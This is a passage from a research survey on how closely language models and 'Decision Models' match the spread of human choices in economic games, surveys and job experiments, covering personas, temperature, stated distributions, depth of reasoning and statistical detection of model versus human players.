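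"Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies" varied its simulated participants by name alone. It took 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data and combined each with "Mr." and "Ms.", which gave 1,000 names. For the ultimatum game, it formed 10,000 pairs of names. Each prompt described a proposer who offers part of $10 and ended mid-sentence, for example with "Ms. Huang decides to". The study then recorded the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject", which equal the shares that an unlimited number of runs would give.

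With the largest of the five GPT models tested in this game, simulated responders almost always accepted half or more of the money and rarely accepted a tenth or less, as people do. The smallest models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The players' names also had a consistent effect. Responders in name pairs that were more likely than others to accept $2 were also more likely to accept $3, and the correlations between acceptance rates at offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9.

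But the names did not create much of the variation. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, and simulated women accepted one from a man about 20% of the time. The acceptance rate across these mixed pairs is 40%, so the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The gap between the two kinds of pair accounts for 0.04 of that, or one sixth, and the rest comes from surnames and chance. Even that sixth may be exaggerated, since human experiments have not found consistent gender differences in this game.

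Aher and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give electric shocks to a protesting victim. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. With so few human participants, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

In the last experiment, simulated participants estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult body or the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses vary widely, but with one of the newer models, a majority of the simulated participants answered all ten questions exactly right. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, at least the middle half of the answers to each question were exact. Aher and colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it comes from the training that makes models more truthful. Varying the participants'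 names could not fix it, because every simulated participant had the same knowledge.

Liang lists this study under the collection of identities, which fits its method. The study aims to simulate a population, and it shows how much the reading of a model's distribution as a population depends on how the researcher makes the simulated people differ.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature does not always make a model's answers as varied as people's. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) found more varied answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, but they still varied much less than people's in every condition. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at temperature 1 gave the highest possible rating in every trial of one condition, while people's ratings varied.

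Raising the temperature can only spread out probabilities that the model already has. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o favoured its top answer over the next one. In some cases the gap in log-probability was 14, which makes the top answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up. At temperature 2, the highest the provider allows, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

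Even if a temperature reproduced the human standard deviation, the variation would have the wrong source, because temperature would make each simulated person's choices erratic instead of making simulated people different from one another.

### Personas

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of personas with a sensitivity score, the share of tests in which a change to the prompt significantly shifted the average choice. They tried 14 personas, which varied gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, on four models in five roles. The average choice shifted significantly in 35.7% of these 280 tests. Occupations shifted choices more often (48.3%) than the other characteristics did (26.3%). Ultimatum responders were the most sensitive role (51.8%) and players in the public goods game the least (12.5%). None of the 112 tests on consistency scores showed a shift, so the personas changed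 the models' preferences but not how coherently they chose.

The score measures how often a shift was detectable, not how large it was. A model that gives $50 in every session shows no variation, so even a tiny change can count as significant. The score also doesn't measure whether the model's choices moved closer to those of the people the persona describes. Wang and colleagues advise against personas unless the research question requires them.

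*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tests the stronger claim that personas recreate human differences. It gives models 50 personas with the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants in coordination games. The personas moved the models closer to people, but the models still did significantly worse than people when players needed to give different answers.

Much more detailed personas can produce a realistic amount of variation but still distribute it wrongly. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, which covers attitudes in 28 countries. Each prompt contained one participant's recorded characteristics, including personal values, and the model answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered. The next table splits the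 variance of the answers into the part a regression could predict from the persona and the remainder, with the total human variance set to 1.

| Source | Predictable from the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's answers vary in total about as much as people's, even though Suchecki and Florès ran it at temperature 0, so comparing dispersion alone would reveal little wrong. But most of Gemini's variation is between personas, whereas most human variation is between people with the same profile. The answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini also had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched person, compared with 0.44 for a regression trained on human answers.

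Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, but repeated sampling did not recover the missing differences. The variance between runs was 0.098 on the same scale, 12% of the remaining human variance.

Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to fully explain why people's answers look less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the share is 39%, although that figure comes from different questions.

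### The form of the question

Answer format affects choices at least as much as personas do. Wang and colleagues' sensitivity score was 55.0% for a multiple-choice list (11 of 20 tests) and 35.7% for personas, but the list had so few tests that the difference is uncertain (p = 0.084).

Format also changed the consistency scores of the two smaller models. In choices about risk, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.980 when it answered 25 budget tasks one after another, 0.902 when it picked from a list of options, and 0.739 when all 25 tasks came in a single prompt. Human samples averaged 0.881 to 0.980, so the model matched the most consistent of them in the first format and fell far below all of them in the third. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 0.994 or above in every format.

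Prompt details that seem harmless can also change a model's choices. Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested became more generous when the prompt asked them to explain their choice or mentioned that a third party would observe it.

Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity to add variation to a model's answers. They put survey questions to GPT-4o with 100 personas, using 36 combinations of option order, question phrasing and persona position in the prompt. The total variation distance from real survey answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect. As they acknowledge, almost any added spread will reduce the distance when a model starts out with nearly none. Their better evidence is that the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Still,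 differences in option order do not explain why people differ from one another, so a closer overall match is weak evidence that the model reproduces the causes of human variation.

### Drawing from a stated distribution

Treating a model as a population assumes that each run is a random draw. Several studies in 2026 tested this assumption by telling models which distribution to draw from.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 standard distributions. When the models gave one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, ten failed the statistical test on every distribution and the other passed on one. With samples this large, a model can fail because of small errors, but these errors were large. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the models' Wasserstein-1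 distances from the target ranged from 0.27 to 0.83. A proper random number generator would get about 0.06, and a model that answered 0 every time would get 0.80.

The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, where they could adjust to the numbers already written. The median model passed one of the 15 distributions and the best passed six. But these numbers depend on one another, so the students in a classroom simulated in a single reply are not independent. In a more natural task, the models described people whose heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the actual standard deviations were between about 1 and 6 cm.

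Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can respond to the probabilities in an instruction and still go wrong, by giving the more probable answer every time. When they asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B. The random-draw Turing test rewards this behaviour most. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of runs, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

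Models get worse at matching a requested distribution during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three families of small models before and after this training. The average total variation distance from the requested distributions was 0.19 to 0.20 before and 0.34 to 0.54 after. They suggest that rewarding one best answer teaches a model to repeat it, and propose rewarding groups of answers as a whole instead, though they have not tried this.

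The order of the options also affects which ones models choose. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that had to pick evenly among five actions tended to choose "up" when the list began with "left", but "left" or "right" when it began with "up".

### Asking for the distribution itself

A researcher can also ask a model, in a single question, what percentage of people would choose each option. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from US opinion surveys. GPT-4o's stated distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the real answers, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 personas. Sampling noise explains only part of this gap, since 100 draws from a true distribution with five equally popular options would still be about 0.08 away from it. Personas that matched the demographics of the actual respondents did no better.

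*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same gap for a biased coin. A model can correctly report that heads has a probability of 70% and still choose heads at a very different rate. But the model only has to copy that figure from the prompt, so the surveys are more informative. Even so, the published survey results may have been in the model's training data.

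The pattern extends to behavioural tasks. On nine of them, *BehaviorBench* found that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution (by Wasserstein distance) when they stated the distribution than when the researchers sampled their answers. Models trained on records of human behaviour were the main exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

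Stated distributions tend instead to spread too widely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared three models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They measured spread with entropy, which rises as answers are divided more evenly among the options. Average entropy was 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' stated distributions, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the probabilities that govern the models' actual answers. The stated distributions were closer to people overall, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match), against 0.77 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities.

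But a guess spread evenly over the options can score well without reflecting any knowledge of the population. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 in its match with one model's stated distribution, although that model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute the close match to Mongolians' answers also being spread almost evenly.

They also found that the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the model's own most likely answer on 37% of the questions. A stated distribution is therefore a forecast about people, and a proper scoring rule is a natural way to judge it. A researcher who needs individual simulated choices can draw them from the forecast with a random number generator. But a company that wants to know what its chatbot will offer in a negotiation has to sample the chatbot's own choices. Decision Models avoid this conflict between stated probabilities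 and the model's own answers because the probabilities they return are their answer.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights that favour keeping the model's own most likely answer on top. Across six models and three surveys, the most likely answer matched the model's own on 71.6% of questions for the stated distribution and 95.6% for the average. The total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The average is closer to the model's behaviour and slightly less accurate about people, but the researcher calculates it, and the model would not produce that spread of answers if it took the survey many times.

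## How closely do models match human choice distributions?

In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues ran the first test of how closely Decision Models, which return a probability for every option, match people's economic choices. They compared ten Decision Models with eight language models on a household spending survey, seven roles from the games that Mei and colleagues used, and a field experiment with job applicants.

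The language models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash, and two smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-4B. Among the Decision Models, the study concentrates on the four with the highest scores on a general index of decision tasks: Mammoth, D1 Ultra, Jev and a model from Perplexity. Perplexity's model scores 56 on the index, and Microsoft's, just outside the four, scores 54.

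### The spending survey

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks US households what they would do if their income next year were 10% higher, or 10% lower, than they expect. Each question has seven possible answers, such as saving all the extra money or spending some and saving some. The researchers took the answers of 1,000 households and gave each model 1,000 personas built from the households' characteristics, such as age, education, state and income bracket. Each model answered once as each persona.

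The human answers have an entropy of about 2.15 bits, roughly that of an even split over four or five options. A program that gives all seven answers the same probability has an entropy of 2.81 bits, so its KL divergence from the human answers is 0.66 bits. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash were slightly closer to the human answers, at about 0.55 bits. The other six language models were further away, at 1.22 to 2.47 bits, even though their 1,000 personas were all different.

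The values are so high because the model never picks some of the options that people choose. After the 1% even mixture, an option that the model never picks has a share of only 0.14%. If 10% of people pick that option, it alone adds 0.6 bits, which is almost as much as the random guesser's total score.

The four leading Decision Models scored between about 0.24 and 0.43, and each matched human choices significantly more closely than any language model did. Neither group had a clearly higher win rate. In six of 36 comparisons, the leading Decision Models won significantly more draws, and in seven they won significantly fewer. Rewording a question, telling the models to act like a human, or removing the language models' standard system prompt did not change the overall pattern.

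The study tested GPT-6 Luna both as a Decision Model and as a language model. It matched the survey about as well as the four leaders as a Decision Model, but scored about 1.61 as a language model. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from how a system answers rather than what it has learned about households.

### The economic games and the random guesser

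In the games, Saxena and colleagues collected 50 answers per role from each language model and sorted them, along with the human answers, into ten bins. The Decision Models chose either among the midpoints of the bins (such as 5, 15 and 25) or among ordered ranges. The study made 80 comparisons between a leading Decision Model and a language model, counting both formats and the extra reasoning settings. In 79 of them, the Decision Model's distribution was significantly closer to the human one, measured by Wasserstein-1 distance. The exception was the comparison of Jev with Qwen3.5-4B when Qwen reasoned before answering.

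By contrast, every language model had a higher win rate than every leading Decision Model, by 5 to 29 percentage points, and several scored above the human self-play baseline.

A random guesser is again a useful check. The table shows how some of the systems did on all three tasks. The values are calculated from the differences that Saxena and colleagues report. The Decision Models' results in the games are for the midpoint format.

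| System | Survey: KL divergence (bits) | Games: Wasserstein-1 relative to a random guesser (points of the range) | Job choices: Wasserstein-1 ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth | 0.24 | 1.3 closer | 1.3 |
| D1 Ultra | 0.34 | 1.3 closer | 1.2 |
| Jev | 0.38 | 7.2 further | 1.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.43 | 2.4 closer | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.55 | 14.7 further | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.55 | 12.6 further | 1.7 |
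| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.27 | 15.5 further | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.61 | 9.8 further | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.92 | 16.5 further | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 | 10.2 further | 1.7 |

In the games, the best Decision Model was only 2.4 points of the range closer to people than a random guesser that ignores the question, and Jev was further from people than the guesser was. The comparison with language models therefore shows mainly that spread-out guesses score better than concentrated ones on this measure. The leading Decision Models' answers do reflect some information about the games, since they won 4 to 9 percentage points more draws than the random guesser.

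The imaginary dictators from earlier sections show why random guessing can do so well. A player who picks evenly among the six gifts from $0 to $50 is $3.50 from the group on Wasserstein-1, whereas the best constant answer, $20, is $18.50 away. But the random player wins 23% of draws, against 37.5% in self-play. If the player instead picks evenly among the eleven amounts from $0 to $100, the distance rises to $23.50, the same as for a player who always gives $50. Random guessing must do best in roles where people use most of the scale, and an average over seven roles does not show these differences.

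The two kinds of system also answered in different formats. The language models could name any number, while the Decision Models chose from a list, and Wang and colleagues found that switching to a list often shifts a language model's average choice. The midpoint list does not contain 50, so a Decision Model that favours an even split has to choose 45 or 55, which could artificially widen its distribution. The missing 50 cannot be the main explanation, though, because the ordered ranges, which include "50-59", gave similar results. Sampling noise cannot be the main explanation either, because with 50 answers a perfect copy of the imaginary dictators would be about 2.7 points of the range away from them, less than most of the gaps between the two kinds of system.

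### Job choices

The third task reuses a field experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017), in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard nine-to-five office job and the same job with a different arrangement, such as working from home or flexible hours. The pay gap between the two jobs varied between applicants. Saxena and colleagues tested 29 pay gaps at two wage levels, with the jobs in both orders and six repetitions, which gives 696 choices per model for each of five arrangements.

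They describe the choices with a curve:

P(A | g) = α + (1 − 2α) Λ(bg + c), with Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the probability of choosing job A when it pays g dollars an hour more than job B, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and c sets where it rises. α allows for inattentive applicants. If 25–30% of applicants choose at random, half of them pick the lower-paying job even when the pay gap is large, so α is about 0.13 to 0.15 and the human curve levels off at around 86%.

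The language models switched abruptly between the jobs, while people shifted gradually. Averaged over the five arrangements, the best language model was $1.55 an hour from the human curves and the best Decision Model was $1.14 away. Before both comparisons, the researchers removed the estimated inattention from the human curves. The figures therefore describe how well the models match attentive applicants, and a simulation of the real applicant pool would also have to include inattentive ones.

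### Limits of the comparison

Saxena and colleagues point out that the survey and the job experiment cover only the United States. All the human data were also public before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the results the models are supposed to predict. They correctly note that exposure does not guarantee a match, but this does not show how the models would do on a new experiment. They recommend testing on unpublished choices and training Decision Models directly on human choices.

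The clearer advantage of Perplexity's model is its speed and cost. Simulating an economy with 10,000 agents over 50 periods would take it an estimated 4.5 to 13.5 hours and cost $3 to $9, compared with one to four days and $400 to $600 for GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

### A close match where people agree

Language models can match people's choices very closely when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Also in November 2026, Foster used a game in which the row player wins by matching the column player's action and the column player wins by mismatching. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001), one of the row player's prizes was much larger than the others, and 96% of people in that role chose the action with the large prize. Even with such a prize, game theory predicts that the row player will choose each action half of the time, because the column player could exploit any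 bias.

Six current models that reasoned before answering, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Almost all the human subjects made the same choice here, so a model that repeats one answer can match the human distribution.

### Average effects without the spread

Most behavioural experiments test whether a treatment changes people's average behaviour, but a model could reproduce that change without matching the spread of people's choices. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models reproduce both in nine experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, queues and suppliers. The human data come from a large replication project in which several research groups repeated each experiment. All 11 language models date from before 2025, among them GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 in four sizes,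 so the results don't describe current systems.

In one experiment, people decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. They typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nine of the 11 models reproduced both errors. Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced the human pattern in seven of the nine experiments. No model reproduced the full pattern in an experiment about queues, where a customer has to infer from a short queue that better-informed customers may have stayed away. DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen models took a long queue as a sign of a good product but did not take a short one as a sign of a bad product, while the GPT models did the reverse.

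The forecasting experiment shows that a replication can succeed even when effect sizes differ greatly. The experiment measures what share of the latest forecasting error a forecaster adds to the next forecast.

| Forecaster | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
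| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

People overreact when demand is stable and underreact slightly when it is unstable. Every model showed both errors and counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more rational than people on average. That fits the first column but not the second, where GPT-4 is much further from the optimum than people are.

Low dispersion also makes an effect easier to detect. With n answers in each of two conditions, the test statistic for a difference Δ between averages is

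t = Δ / (σ √(2/n))

where σ is the standard deviation. If a model's σ is a third of the human one, an effect a third as large gives the same t. The researchers matched the human sample sizes and required p < 0.01, so a narrow model could pass with a much weaker effect than people show.

The Wasserstein distances between model and human choices were considerable for all 11 models. In the ordering experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while even the strongest models' orders clustered on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B's written reasoning suggests one explanation. When the model justified repeating an order because demand was uncertain, its simulated choices tended to be too uniform and further from people's. People in these experiments often adjust their orders towards the latest demand figure or change their approach after a bad day, even when that is unwise.

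### Depth of reasoning

In the two-thirds game, players name a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists sort players by how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players pick at random, so their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and names 33.3, two thirds of 50. A level-2 player names 22.2, and a level-k player names 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. Human groups contain players at several levels, which produces much of the spread in their choices.

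In the working paper *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo argues that a language model has only one level of strategic reasoning, which it recalls for a familiar type of game and then keeps. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on a two-thirds game and a ten-round public goods game. The tests covered 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and prompt framing.

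No combination matched the human distribution in the public goods game. The average KS statistic was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size, while chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.20 for groups of this size. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average. In the two-thirds game, the largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. That number is 100 × (2/3)², the result of two steps of reasoning from the top of the scale instead of the middle.

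Raising the temperature only widened the spike around a model's usual answer. Pooling different set-ups had a larger effect, increasing the relative dispersion from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But these results come from one family of older models, Qwen, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Teo acknowledges that larger models do change their behaviour in the last round, which the Qwen models almost never did.

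Besides the two-thirds game, Kader and Lee tested a less familiar game in which two players each try to guess a multiple of the other's number. They estimated each player's average number of reasoning steps from 16 rounds with different multiples and ranges.

| Player | Average steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.84 | 1.78–4.08 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.94 | 1.29–2.91 |
| People (88) | 1.78 | 0.81–3.00 |
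| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 | 0.68–2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.00–1.43 |

The intervals overlap a lot, so the middle of this ranking is uncertain. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 because both models almost always failed to find the best reply, even when told the other player's number.

The models rank differently in the money-request game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. People mostly ask for 18 or 17, which takes two or three steps of this reasoning. Of the six models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned as deeply as people, while o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet often chose 20 or seemed to choose at random.

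The game has no single best answer. In equilibrium, every amount x that a player sometimes asks for earns 20 on average, so the other player asks for x + 1 with probability (20 − x)/20. The probabilities are 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, with the remaining 25% for 15. A model that nearly always asks for 19 or 20 therefore differs from the equilibrium as well as from human choices.

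In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 sessions of the money-request game with each of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and compared the answers with those of 108 people. Most models chose 19 or 20. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose answers covered every level and varied more than people's. All eight models' distributions differed significantly from people's (permutation test on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, p < 0.001).

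Gao and colleagues then tried to fix the mismatch. Instructions to think step by step, demographic personas and worked examples all failed, and the models tended to copy the examples they received. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper on the game brought their choices closer to the human distribution, but the difference remained significant. Only GPT-4o, after the researchers had trained it on the human subjects' own choices and explanations, made choices that the test could not distinguish from the human ones. Because it was trained on data from the same game, this result is weak evidence that it would match people in new games.

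Familiarity may explain why models do better in the two-thirds game. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the rules of each game, the models were right 75–100% of the time for the two-thirds game and almost never for the money-request game. Kader and Lee's results also suggest that familiarity matters. When they changed the multiplier from two thirds to four thirds, so that each step moves up towards 100, o1-preview's estimated depth of reasoning fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95 and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 4.00 to zero. They attribute this to the published literature, which mostly covers the downward version.

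### Do more capable models match people better?

Some evidence suggests that more capable models match human choices more closely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally had lower Wasserstein distances, and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to reproduce six of the nine experiments, while the 72B version failed to reproduce two. The four leading Decision Models rank in the same order on the spending survey as on the index of general decision-making, from Mammoth to Perplexity. But Perplexity's model came closest in the job choices, so the pattern does not hold for every task.

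Results from 2024 suggest the opposite. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave* compared 17 models on the MobLab games. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models, was closest to people on Wasserstein distance. The five families' flagship models were all further away, and newer or larger versions usually gave less varied answers. GPT-4 also reasoned less deeply than GPT-3.5 in the money-request game.

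Among current models, a higher price does not consistently mean a closer match to human choices. GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, yet Luna was closer to people on the survey and in the games, while Sol was closer in the job choices. In the games, more reasoning improved the match. Qwen3.5-4B moved 8.9 points of the range closer to people when it reasoned first, giving it the lowest distance and the highest win rate of any language model in the games. This small model was also by far the slowest, at 657 seconds per answer.

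A plausible explanation is that as models become more capable, their behaviour first approaches that of people and then moves past it. In the table of reasoning steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is below people and o1-preview is above them, which fits this explanation. A more capable model would then look more human on tasks that people do well, and less human on tasks where people make systematic mistakes. This would also explain why Saxena and colleagues find frontier models becoming too rational, while Zhang and colleagues, whose models were weaker and often below the human level, find progress.

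*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

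Affonso's benchmark for human cooperation is about 37%. OpenAI's models fell from above that level to below it, while Google's rose past it. The comparison is loose because the benchmark comes from one-shot games and the models played ten rounds. A better comparison is the last round, where people who know the game is ending still cooperate 10–20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never did, though it had cooperated more than half of the time in the ninth round.

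The developer's influence suggests that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant matters as much as capability. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, isolated this step by comparing 120 pairs of open models before and after it. They gave each model the history of a game up to a human player's decision and measured how well its predicted probabilities for the player's next move correlated with 10,050 actual decisions.

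In bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games, the versions without assistant training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Their advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest. The assistants predicted people better in single-round games (57 of 71 pairs) and in choices between lotteries (62 of 90). They also did better in the first round of three of the repeated games, but lost that advantage from the second round on.

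Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. The predictions are accurate when people behave roughly that way, but not once they start to retaliate or bluff in response to what has happened. Correlation does not measure the spread of choices, so a model could rank the decisions correctly and still be far too certain about each one.

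## Can a trained detector still tell the model from people?

The judge in the random-draw Turing test knows how common each choice is among people but nothing about the model. In a footnote, Mei and colleagues consider a judge who also knows how often the model makes each choice, but they set this version aside because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge. In practice, anybody can easily get this knowledge by asking a public chatbot the same question a thousand times.

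### A judge who knows both distributions

Suppose the judge sees a single choice, and a person and the model are equally likely to have made it. The judge does best by naming whichever side makes that choice more often. If pₖ is the human share of option k and qₖ is the model's share, the chance of being right is

½ Σₖ max(pₖ, qₖ) = ½ + ½ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The formula works because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, expresses the same result as a minimum error rate of ½(1 − TV).

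In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.67% of its sessions and people in 45.12%, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.47 and the best possible accuracy is 73%. The judge attributes every "push" (cooperate) to GPT-4 and every "pull" (defect) to a person, which is right for 92% of GPT-4's choices and 55% of people's. In the dictator game and as proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 always chose $50, so TV in each game is the share of people who chose another amount.

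| Role | GPT-4's win rate in random draws | Human self-play win rate | Best accuracy of the informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 24.8% | 73% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1% | 39.6% | 83% |
| Dictator | 45.6% | 39.7% | 90% |

Of these three roles, the informed judge has the most trouble detecting GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, where it did far worse than people in random draws. GPT-4 is easier to detect in the other two, where it beat the human baseline. For example, $50 is a typical human gift, but GPT-4 always gives $50, so any other amount must have come from a person. Mei and colleagues note that a model that always makes the most common human choice would always lose to such a judge, though strictly it would tie whenever the person made the same choice.

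These accuracies assume that a participant is equally likely to be a bot or a person. If only one participant in 20 is a bot, a "push" raises the probability that the participant is a bot from 5% to just under 10%, so the judge should still answer "person" every time.

A judge does much better with more choices from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, unless the two distributions are identical, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. If the judge sees first-round choices from five separate sessions, either all by GPT-4 or all by different people, the best possible accuracy rises from 73% to 90%. With ten sessions it is 96%.

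### The Turing tournament

Economists had the idea of automating the judge well before today's chatbots. Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006) set two kinds of program against each other in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*. An emulator receives a table of payoffs and produces the choices of a group of simulated players. A detector receives the same table and one group's choices, and returns the probability that the group was human.

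Each detector's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, averaged over all groups and games. This is the proper scoring rule discussed earlier. A detector that always answers 50% scores −0.693, and a single answer that gives the truth a probability of 1% scores −4.6. The winning emulator is the one that the best detector rates most likely to be human.

The human data came from three experiments at the California Institute of Technology and Pasadena City College, each with 14 or 16 subjects. The subjects played eight two-person games for 50 rounds each. They kept the same partner throughout a game and saw the partner's choice after every round. The emulators included four standard models of how people learn:

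- **Cournot best reply** picks the move that would have been best against the partner's last move.
- **Fictitious play** picks the best move against the partner's average behaviour so far.
- **Adjusted reinforcement** repeats moves more often if they have paid well.
- **Experience-weighted attraction** also gives some credit to moves that would have paid well.

The researchers added an emulator that played at random and two new emulators. One of the new emulators, Alg1, looked for outcomes that were good for both players, tried to coordinate on them, and punished a partner who deviated.

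The learning models differed most from people in games that reward coordination. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A match paid 18 points to the player who preferred that option and 6 to the other, and a mismatch paid 3 each. People often took turns, so each player averaged 12 points a round. None of the four learning models did this. Pairs using fictitious play mostly settled on one player's favourite. Together, the two players earned 23.5 points a round, close to the maximum of 24 and more than the human groups' 17.6 to 21.7, so comparing total earnings would not show that they failed to take turns.

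One detector counted these alternations.

| Detector | Sign of human play | Score, all eight games | Score, Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Players take turns between the best outcomes | −0.684 | −0.279 |
| Constant 50% | None | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Payoff change | Earnings differ between the first and last rounds | −0.742 | −0.652 |
| Fast convergence | Players nearly always repeat the same move | −0.830 | −0.777 |
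| High payoffs | Players earn a lot | −0.908 | −1.127 |

The coordination detector barely won, with the same overall score as a detector that always gave the truth a probability of 50.5%. It answered 50% in four games, where it found nothing to look for, and did badly in one of the two stag hunts, in which players have to coordinate on the more rewarding of several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, it gave each of the three human groups at least a 94% probability of being human.

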